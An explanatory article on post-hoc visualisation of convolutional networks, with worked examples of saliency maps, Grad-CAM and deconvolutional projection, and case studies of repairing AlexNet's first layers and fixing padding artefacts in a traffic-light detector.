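# Visualising the internals of trained convolutional networks to improve robustness and verify them before deployment

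## What a convolutional network computes and the ways to look inside it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into scores, such as one for each kind of object the image might show. It passes the image through layers of small filters. Training sets the numbers in these filters, starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled images until the scores match the labels. People used CNNs to read characters in the 1990s, and CNNs came into wide use after 2012, when a CNN called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. They now help to read medical scans, steer vehicles and check identities.

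AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers, as Qin, Yu and colleagues note in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (2018). No one can check such a network by reading its numbers, so developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set of images held back from training. Post-hoc visualisation adds another kind of evidence by producing pictures of what the trained network computes, without changing the network.

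### From pixels to scores

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image is three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a filter (or kernel), a small grid of weights, over the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called the feature map. The filter and its map together count as one unit of the layer. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect the same edge in another.

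This example is small enough to work through by hand. The image $I$ below has a bright bar, two pixels wide and three tall, on a dark background. The filter $K$ has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right.

$$I=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At the top left the filter covers four dark pixels and the sum is 0. One step to the right, its right column lies on the bar and its left column does not, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. After another step the bar fills the whole window and the weights cancel to 0. At the last position only the left column touches the bar, which gives −2. Repeating this down the image produces the feature map $F$:

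$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&-2\\0&2&0&-2\\0&1&0&-1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter is an edge detector. Its map is positive where the picture turns from dark to bright and negative where it turns back. (A real layer also adds a constant to every sum, which is zero here.)

Next comes the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces every negative number with zero: $\max(0,x)$. The right-hand edge of the bar vanishes from the map at this step, and some other filter has to carry it if the network needs it. Max-pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block:

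$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Four numbers now represent a dark-to-bright edge on the left of the picture, stronger at the top, but they no longer give its exact column. Moving the bar one pixel to the left leaves $P$ unchanged, while moving it one pixel to the right pushes the edge into the next block and changes $P$. Pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts but not others.

The filter above moved one pixel at a time, a stride of 1. A stride of 2 skips every other position and roughly halves the map. Maps also shrink because the filter cannot hang over the edge. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 filters, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200 and so cut away 30% of it. The usual remedy is padding, a border of zeros around the input. For an input of side $i$, a filter of side $k$, padding $p$ and stride $s$, Dumoulin and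 Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the side of the output as

$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

For the bar this is (5 − 2) + 1 = 4. Because the formula rounds down, a 3×3 filter with stride 2 and one pixel of padding gives an output of side 3 for an input of side 5 or side 6. With the larger input, the filter stops short of the bottom row and right-hand column of the padded input, so the padding zeros enter the sums along the top and left edges but not along the bottom and right. This difference can't be detected from the output's size.

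A filter in the second layer spans all the feature maps of the first layer at once, and so on upwards. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and deeper ones to shapes and parts of objects. At the end, in networks like AlexNet, fully connected layers combine every value of the last maps into one score $a_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to one:

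$$P_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_n e^{a_n}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most inspection methods start from the raw scores, because a class's probability can rise without any change in its own score if the other scores fall.

### What a test score leaves open

Developers normally draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training set. A high test score means that the network handles unseen images of the same kind, but it does not show which rule the network applies, since two rules that agree on the whole collection get the same score.

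In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of this. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features separated the two classes: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. A convolutional network would not learn this particular shortcut, because its filters apply the same weights everywhere, but it can still classify cows by the grass around them.

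More test images from the same source would not have exposed the fault. To find it, someone must either suspect the link and test on images where it does not hold, or look at what the network computes.

### Five kinds of picture

| What the inspector views | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a filter | Which input pattern does this filter match? | Deeper layers: their weights apply to other feature maps, not to colours, and the eye can make little of them |
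| The feature maps for one image | Which units are active here, and where? | What the activity stands for, and whether the output depends on it |
| The real images that most activate a unit | What do the unit's strongest examples have in common? | Which of the common properties matters; weaker responses; anything missing from the collection |
| A synthesised image (feature visualisation) | What input would drive the unit hardest? | How the unit behaves on ordinary images |
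| An attribution map | Which parts of this image get credit for this output? | Which property of those parts mattered; every other image |

Feature maps are the easiest to obtain, since the network computes them anyway. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, released a tool that displays the activations of every layer live while a webcam feeds the network. This can reveal obvious defects even if the viewer doesn't know what a unit represents. For example, a filter whose map stays at zero for many different images is probably dead, meaning it contributes nothing.

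The images that activate a unit most strongly can be ambiguous. If the top ten all show boats, the unit may respond to hulls or to water. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that synthesising an image can help to separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it, because the optimiser changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation. Synthesised images have their own problems, as the units of InceptionV1 show.

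### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Attribution maps depend on derivatives. During training, backpropagation computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It can also compute how a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a map. Their reasoning starts from a model in which the score is a plain weighted sum of pixels, $S_c(I)=w_c^{\top}I+b_c$. There the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A CNN is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$. Each pixel has three of them, one per colour channel $r$, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

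$$M_{ij}=\max_{r}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel with derivatives 0.1, −0.7 and 0.3 gets a saliency of 0.7, the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score if it grew brighter shows up just as strongly as one that would raise it. The map also describes only tiny changes. To learn what happens when a whole object disappears, an inspector has to cover it and run the network again. The method is similar to deconvolutional projection, the technique behind the AlexNet repair, but its backward pass treats the ReLU differently.

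Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where units respond to larger parts of objects but still keep their rough position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$, by averaging the derivatives of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of that map:

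$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Suppose the layer has only two maps. Let $A^1$ be the pooled grid from the bright bar and $A^2$ the output of some other filter, with invented gradients $G^1$ and $G^2$ for the class "lamp post":

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

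The gradients average to 0.5 and −0.2, so the edge map counts for the class and the other map counts against it. The weighted sum and the final result are

$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.5&-0.6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;L=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM highlights the left side of the image, most strongly at the top. The map is blank at the bottom right, where $A^2$ was strongest, although that area holds evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately keep only positive values because negative ones probably belong to other classes. An inspector who wants the counter-evidence can flip the sign of the gradients, which in this example highlights only the bottom right, with a value of 0.6. Averaging also discards the differences among the four gradients in $G^1$, which range from 0.2 to 0.8.

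Real maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer CNN, has maps of 14×14 cells for an input of 224×224 pixels, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels. Pixel gradients are much finer but separate the classes badly. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same under guided backpropagation, a sharpened form of the gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of map and asked 43 online workers which of two objects each picture depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. The experiment measured how well a map distinguishes one class from another. It did not test whether attribution maps lead people to real faults, and the results of experiments with planted faults are less encouraging.

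The same paper gives an example of Grad-CAM exposing a wrong cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Accuracy was good on other pictures from the search engine but dropped to 82% at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90%. That figure comes from a test set they call "more balanced", so the new training data may not account for all of the eight-point gain, though the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

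### Inspecting after the fact, or building for inspection

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished network without changing it. Alternatively, a model can be designed so that its explanation is part of its computation. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, is a limited example. It removes the fully connected layers and makes each class score a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. The resulting map shows how much each location contributes to the score, with no approximation. But CAM requires changing the network's architecture and retraining it. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the modified VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 33.4% on ImageNet, against 30.4% for the original.

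Post-hoc inspection does not reduce a network's accuracy, and it examines the same network that will be deployed. Its weakness is that the picture it produces is separate from the network's computation, so a persuasive picture can be misleading about what the network computes.

### Kinds of robustness

A network is robust if it keeps giving the right output when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) distinguish three kinds of change: noise and distortion, a shift in the source of the data, and deliberate attack. Robustness to one kind is weak evidence of robustness to the others.

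*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness to noise and distortion, including blur, snow, poor light and compression. The paper reports negligible change in relative corruption robustness from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks, despite years of progress in accuracy on clean test images.

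A CNN can perform worse on images from a new source even when every image is sharp. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a CNN on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pneumonia was far more common in one training system (34.2%) than in the other (1.2%), and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate CNN could identify the hospital almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heat maps of that token come from this second network, so they show that the cue was available but not that the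 pneumonia network used it. Better evidence of use comes from another experiment, in which the team resampled the training data to vary only the difference in prevalence between the hospitals. When prevalence was equal, AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from outside them. When pneumonia was about a hundred times as common at one of the hospitals, AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from outside.

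Attacks are the worst case because the attacker searches for the most damaging change. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Selvaraju and colleagues made one from a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat. VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 for the original photograph, but gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 after an alteration too faint to notice. These attacks, called evasion attacks, do not change the network. In a poisoning attack, the adversary instead tampers with the training data and can plant a trojan, a hidden response to a chosen trigger.

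### Inspection, testing and proof

Verification means showing that a network meets a stated requirement. The requirement has to be specific enough to verify, such as "finds 90% of pneumonia cases at this level of blur" rather than "works on blurred X-rays".

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the requirement. The results may also hold for similar inputs if the sample is good, but a proof covers every input in a defined set. For example, the edge filter's four weights are all 1 or −1, so if no pixel changes by more than 0.1, no sum can change by more than 0.4. The value 2 in the feature map must therefore stay between 1.6 and 2.4 under every change of that size. For a whole classifier, the usual requirement has the same form: no change smaller than $\epsilon$ to this image may change the predicted class. This is much harder to prove, because every ReLU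 can be on or off and $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations. The proof also holds only for the set in the requirement, so a proof about changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not cover fog, which can change pixels by more than that.

Inspection alone rarely shows that a requirement holds, but it gives developers a specific suspicion that a test can confirm or refute. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives a clear example. The researchers suspected that their networks were relying on laterality markers, the labels that tell left from right on an X-ray, so they swapped the markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Where neither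 tests nor proofs alone settle whether a requirement holds, developers can combine test and proof results with inspection findings in a documented argument that the system is fit for a particular use.

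## Repairing the first layers of AlexNet

When AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, nobody could explain why its filter sizes and strides worked, so designers looked for better ones by trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to guide this search with visualisations. They trained a copy of AlexNet whose error was within 0.1 points of the published figure, studied pictures of its first two layers, and changed the design where the pictures looked wrong. The changed network made fewer errors. AlexNet is now obsolete, but this repair is an early example of using pictures of a network's layers to decide what to change in its design.

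### Projecting one activation back to pixels

An inspector can view first-layer weights directly, but deeper filters need another method. Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of a trained CNN in reverse. Zeiler and others had proposed it in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels, but here it learns nothing and simply reuses the trained filters. The projection has six steps:

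1. Run an image through the network. In every max-pooling block, record which position held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: move each value back to the position its switch gives, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: pass the result through a ReLU.
5. Filter: convolve with the layer's own filters, transposed, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.
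6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where a layer has no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

The bright bar from the earlier example shows what this does. Its pooled grid $P$ had a 1 at the bottom left, and the switch for that value points to the third row and second column of the feature map. Unpooling puts the 1 back there and rectifying leaves it alone. Convolving with the flipped filter then stamps a copy of the original filter onto the patch of image that produced the activation:

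$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&-1&1&0&0\\0&-1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result shows a dark-to-bright edge in its exact column, which $P$ alone could not give. It still differs from the image. The pixel in row 4, column 3 was dark because the bar ended at the third row, but it is bright in $R$ because the filter's pattern continues there. In deeper layers many of these filter patterns overlap, and the projection looks like a fragment of the original photograph with the contributing parts emphasised.

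Much of that likeness depends on the switches. Zeiler and Fergus had already used the projection in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013). The pictures kept many of the image's edges with max-pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no largest value to record. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max-pooling and found that the method no longer produced sharp, recognisable pictures for its higher layers.

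Simonyan and colleagues showed that the projection differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. Let $R$ be the signal arriving from the layer above and $X$ the ReLU's input in the forward pass. Backpropagation passes $R$ on wherever $X>0$, while the projection passes it on wherever $R>0$. So only backpropagation passes on a signal of −3 at a ReLU that was on, and only the projection passes on a signal of 3 at a ReLU that was off. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, passes $R$ on only where both $X$ and $R$ are positive.

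### Faults in the first two layers

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations in the validation images back into pixel space and showed each projection beside the image patch that produced it. In their finished network, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses.

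The pictures of AlexNet's first two layers showed problems. The first-layer filters matched either fine stripes (very high frequencies) or broad, slow changes in brightness (very low frequencies), with few filters in between, and some filters were dead. The second layer showed aliasing, a false pattern that appears when samples are too far apart to capture a fine one.

Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. If a photograph contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the response of a matching filter also rises and falls every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the network reads that response only at pixels 0, 4, 8 and so on. Each reading comes a fifth of a cycle earlier in the pattern than the one before, so the readings trace out a slower wave that repeats every 20 pixels. The second layer receives this wave as if it were in the photograph. With a stride of 2,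 the readings are close enough together to preserve the 5-pixel pattern. A stride of 4 can represent only patterns that repeat over more than 8 pixels, and a stride of 2 those that repeat over more than 4.

To fix these problems, Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. New visualisations showed more distinctive first-layer filters, fewer dead ones, and no aliasing in the second layer. On the 50,000 validation images, top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class is wrong, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%, a reduction of about 1,050 images. Top-5 error, the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-ranked, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

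Another fault came to light while a network was still training. Pictures of the first layer showed that a few filters had grown so strong that they dominated the rest. Zeiler and Fergus responded by capping the size of every convolutional filter. They measured size by the root mean square (RMS) of a filter's weights, which is the square root of the average squared weight, and whenever it exceeded 0.1 they scaled the whole filter $w$ back down:

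$$w\leftarrow\frac{0.1}{\mathrm{RMS}(w)}\,w$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* caps each filter's RMS at 0.1, so a filter with an RMS of 0.4 would have all its weights divided by 4. This weakens the filter's response but keeps its pattern. The paper describes the cap as crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128, but gives no error rate for a network without it.

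### Covering parts of the image

A projection could look convincing and still misrepresent what drives a unit. Zeiler and Fergus checked theirs with occlusion, which needs no backward pass. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each position, and recorded the total activity of the strongest layer-5 feature map and the probability of the correct class. If the projection is right, the map's activity should drop when the square covers the structure shown in the projection, and it did in their three examples.

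The test also showed that the most active feature map does not always respond to the part of the image that determines the classification, so inspecting only that map would have been misleading for two of the three example images. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most active map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network classified the image as "tennis ball" because the ball was still visible. For a photograph of a car, the most active map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the third image, the most active map responded to people's faces, but the correct classification depended on a dog.

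Projections can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in a feature map's top images. The nine image patches that activated one layer-5 map most strongly seemed to have little in common, because their foreground objects differed. The projections showed the grass behind the objects but not the objects themselves. Such a map could support a shortcut, such as identifying cows by their pasture, but it could also serve classes for which grass is reasonable evidence. Zeiler and Fergus did not trace which classes depended on the map, so it is worth investigating, but whether it causes a fault is unknown.

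Later work gave reason to be careful with such pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, projected class scores of VGG-16 back to the pixels and found that the picture hardly changed when they chose a different class, which measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images confirmed. When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network answered "busby", the gradient map changed greatly but the deconvolutional picture stayed almost the same. Even a network with random weights gave recognisable pictures. From a mathematical analysis, they attribute the weak dependence on class to the projection's ReLU rule, the max-pooling switches and the small size of convolutional filters, which together partly recover the input image whatever the class.

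This criticism only slightly weakens the AlexNet diagnosis. The frequency gaps were visible directly in the first-layer weights, without projection, and the aliasing appeared in layer 2, close to the pixels. Nie and colleagues tested scores at the network's output. The grass map is closer to the output, and none of the three published occlusion examples covers it.

### How much credit the pictures deserve

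Zeiler and Fergus based the change on the pictures, but they could show that it helped only by retraining the network. The size of the gain does not measure the value of the diagnosis, because their network also differed from AlexNet in other ways. AlexNet's designers had split it across two graphics processors, so they left out many connections in layers 3 to 5. Zeiler and Fergus restored those connections and gave layer 2 a stride of 2. They did not report results for a network that differed from AlexNet only in the first layer.

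They also found improvements that no picture had suggested. Widening layers 3 to 5 to 512, 1,024 and 512 feature maps brought the top-1 error down by a further 0.9 points. OverFeat, a pair of networks from the same university, complicates the matter further. Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, who included Fergus, stated simply that a larger first-layer stride helps speed and hurts accuracy. They did not appeal to pictures. Their fast network kept AlexNet's first-layer filter size and stride and still had a lower error than AlexNet:

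| Network | First-layer filters | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, retrained copy | 11×11, stride 4 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Repaired network | 7×7, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Repaired network, wider layers 3–5 | 7×7, stride 2 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| OverFeat, fast | 11×11, stride 4 | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| OverFeat, accurate | 7×7, stride 2 | 35.6% | 14.7% |

The two OverFeat networks also differ in depth and in their number of feature maps, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the first layer either.

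The case for the repair lacks a comparison with an ordinary search, in which designers vary one setting at a time and keep what works. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) later ran such a search in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and smaller images so that each network trained in about a day. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) steadily instead of in sudden drops raised top-1 accuracy from 47.1% to 49.3%. The AlexNet repair produced a gain of about the same size, but this one required no inspection of the network's internals. However, their list of settings omits the first layer's filter size and stride, so their search cannot show whether trial and error would have found the same repair.

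The best case for the pictures is that they saved effort. One training run took Zeiler and Fergus around 12 days on a single graphics processor, so a broad search would have been slow, and the pictures pointed to one layer and a direction of change. The amount of effort saved is unknown because the published results do not include how many other changes the pictures suggested or how many of those failed.

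Other designers soon adopted the new first layer. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) used it in two of the three networks in *Return of the Devil in the Details*. They gave their medium network a larger stride in layer 2 to keep computing time reasonable, since halving the first stride roughly quadruples the number of positions in each feature map. Their fast network, with stride 4, trained in 5 days and their slow one in 3 weeks. AlexNet's large stride therefore saved computing time, and the repair gave up some of that speed for accuracy. The VGG networks of 2014 went further, with 3×3 filters and a stride of 1.

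All these error rates were measured on clean photographs, so they are weak evidence of robustness. Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, scaled and rotated five images, and found that the repaired network's output was stable under shifting and scaling but generally not under rotation. They did not report the same test for AlexNet, so it is unclear whether the repair made any difference. Researchers later studied stride for its effect on robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes changing one stride in a ResNet from 2 to 1, which enlarges the final feature maps for a 32×32 image from 4×4 to 8×8.

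### Building class groups into AlexNet

A second redesign of AlexNet started from a visualisation of its classification errors. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) built a tool called Blocks around the confusion matrix. Each row of this matrix is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell gives the number of images with that pairing. They sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that similar ones were next to each other, which revealed two large blocks along the diagonal, one for natural objects and one for man-made things. These blocks contained more than 98% of the errors, such as confusing one dog breed with another. The networks rarely confused an animal with a machine.

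The team then investigated where in the network this grouping arises. They used Blocks to display the average response of every unit in a layer to every class, and trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's output to see which classes that layer already separated. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the final layer, but separating individual classes required the deeper layers. Training followed the same order. AlexNet already distinguished the major groups after one pass through the training images, and it learned finer distinctions later.

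Alsallakh and colleagues used this to change how AlexNet is trained. They attached side branches to its convolutional layers, each of which had to sort images into groups that its layer could separate. The first layer's branch had only three groups, and later branches had more. Training adjusted the weights to reduce errors in these branches as well as in the final answer. The team then removed the branches, so the network was the same size as before. Top-1 error fell from 42.6% to 34.33% and top-5 error from 19.6% to 13.02%.

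That gain is much larger than the one from the first-layer repair, though from a weaker starting point. The team credited it entirely to the class groups, but their experiment does not establish this. Extra error signals in the early layers might help whatever the groups are, and the team noted that the branches train those layers more directly. They reported no control with branches for arbitrary groups, which would have separated the two explanations.

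Blocks also showed that GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) depends on colour. Of the four units most relevant to "strawberry" in one middle layer, the first responded to red objects, two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural shapes. Unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs did not activate the first unit, and the network often misclassified them. Alsallakh and colleagues then converted the validation set to greyscale. Precision, the share of images assigned to a group that belong there, fell by 60 points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles, whose training photographs vary widely in colour. They recommended adding greyscale or more varied training images for the affected classes, but did not report retraining the network to test this.

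## A traffic-light detector that missed lights at certain heights

A traffic-light detector found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next. The car had moved forward between the frames, so the light appeared at a slightly different height in the image. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so a shift this small should make little difference. In *Mind the Pad* (2021), Alsallakh, who had led the work on Blocks, and a new team including Kokhlikyan traced the failure to padding, the border of zeros that keeps feature maps from shrinking.

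The detector is a public SSD (single-shot detector) model, which locates and classifies objects in one pass. A small CNN called MobileNet computes its feature maps. The 11th convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 45×80 cells each, and SSD uses them directly to find small objects.

### From stray lines to the padding

Inspecting 512 maps for every scene is impractical, so the team averaged each filter's maps over the whole test set to see where that filter was usually active. One filter responded mainly to the top half of the image and another mainly to the road. Both averages also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes, and the lines remained when the team averaged all 512 maps. Averaging blurs the features of individual scenes, because they appear in different places, and reinforces anything that keeps appearing in the same place.

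The team fed the network an all-zero image to remove the scene. With nothing to detect, every feature map should be constant. The first layer's average map was constant, but the second layer's had a border one pixel wide that was lower on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border grew thicker and more uneven in later layers. At the eighth ReLU, it began to spread inwards as lines like those in the maps of real scenes.

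The first layer is unaffected because its padding matches the zeros of the image. Each filter then adds a constant, so the layer's outputs are no longer zero, but the next layer still pads them with zeros. Suppose every input to that next layer is 0.5 and a 3×3 filter has nine weights of 0.2. In the interior, the sum is 9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Along an edge, three of the weights fall on padding and the sum drops to 0.6. In a corner, five do, and the sum drops to 0.4. Negative weights on one side would raise the sum there instead, so the four borders can differ. The following 3×3 layer spreads the disturbance one pixel further in.

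### Mapping the score by position

The lines matter only if they affect the detector's output. SSD treats each of the 45×80 cells as a possible location for an object and gives it a score for each class, including "background". It correctly classified every cell of the zero image as background, but a band of cells near the top had higher background scores and much lower traffic-light scores than the rest, so the team suspected that the detector would miss real lights there.

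They tested this on a road scene with a clearly visible traffic light in the band. The detector gave the light a score of 7%, far below the cutoff for reporting it. When they shifted the image up or down, the score was high. They then made images with a single traffic light at a chosen position, ran the detector on each, and plotted the scores as a map. The detector failed exactly when the light was in the band.

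Next, before any retraining, they switched the detector to symmetric padding, which fills the border with a mirror image of the values beside it, so a constant map stays constant. The detector could now find lights in the former blind band, and its score was nearly the same across most of the image, apart from a regular ripple caused by SSD's grid of locations. Lights near the right and bottom edges were still hard to detect.

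This is better evidence about the cause than the AlexNet repair, because the team changed only the padding and kept the trained weights. It also helps to rule out aliasing, the stride fault in AlexNet, which can make detections flicker in the same way. Errors from aliasing would tend to repeat at regular intervals across the image, and changing the padding should not remove them.

The team then retrained the detector with symmetric padding, which raised its average precision. Average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of lights found, across all score cutoffs. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is a large enough fraction of the total area the two boxes cover.

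| Required overlap | Zero padding | Symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The gain is about 3 points when a rough box is enough and 7.4 points when the required overlap is 0.50. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more accurate boxes rather than newly found lights. With the zero image, the lines also distorted the boxes that SSD proposed, which fits this explanation.

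### When the zeros enter on only two sides

The lights near the right and bottom edges remained hard to detect because of a related fault, uneven padding. It arises when a filter with a stride of 2 stops short of the last padded row and column, as in the earlier example with an input of side 6. A layer reads all its padding only if the division in the output-size formula leaves no remainder. For a layer $i$ that turns a map of height $h_{i-1}$ into one of height $h_i$, with filter side $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$, this means:

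$$h_{i-1}=s(h_i-1)+k-2p$$

The same condition applies to the width. With a 3×3 filter, stride 2 and padding 1, an input 224 pixels high gives 112 output rows, but the condition requires a height of 2 × 111 + 3 − 2 = 223. The filter covers 225 of the 226 padded rows and never reaches the zeros at the bottom. An input 225 pixels high gives 113 output rows and meets the condition, since 2 × 112 + 3 − 2 = 225.

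Most ImageNet classifiers take images of 224×224 pixels. ResNet and MobileNet halve their maps five times, to sides of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and the condition fails every time. An input side of 225 gives sides of 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and the condition always holds. Any input side that is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257, works for these networks. VGG-16 halves its maps with 2×2 pooling and no padding, so 224 fits and 225 does not.

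Uneven padding also affects what the filters learn. During training at 224 pixels, filters in the halving layers encounter zeros at the top and left more often than at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters in each layer of three ResNets and found that some averages near the halving layers were clearly lopsided. They then retrained the networks at 225 pixels. The extra row and column held a constant value, so they added no information about the image. The average filters became much more symmetric, and top-1 accuracy rose in all five networks tested:

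| Network | 224×224 | 225×225 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

Gains this small could come from chance differences between training runs, and the table gives only one result per network and size. The paper's appendix lists a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels with zero padding that reached 76.15%, slightly more than the one trained at 225. Still, if the change made no difference, the chance of all five networks improving would be only about 1 in 32.

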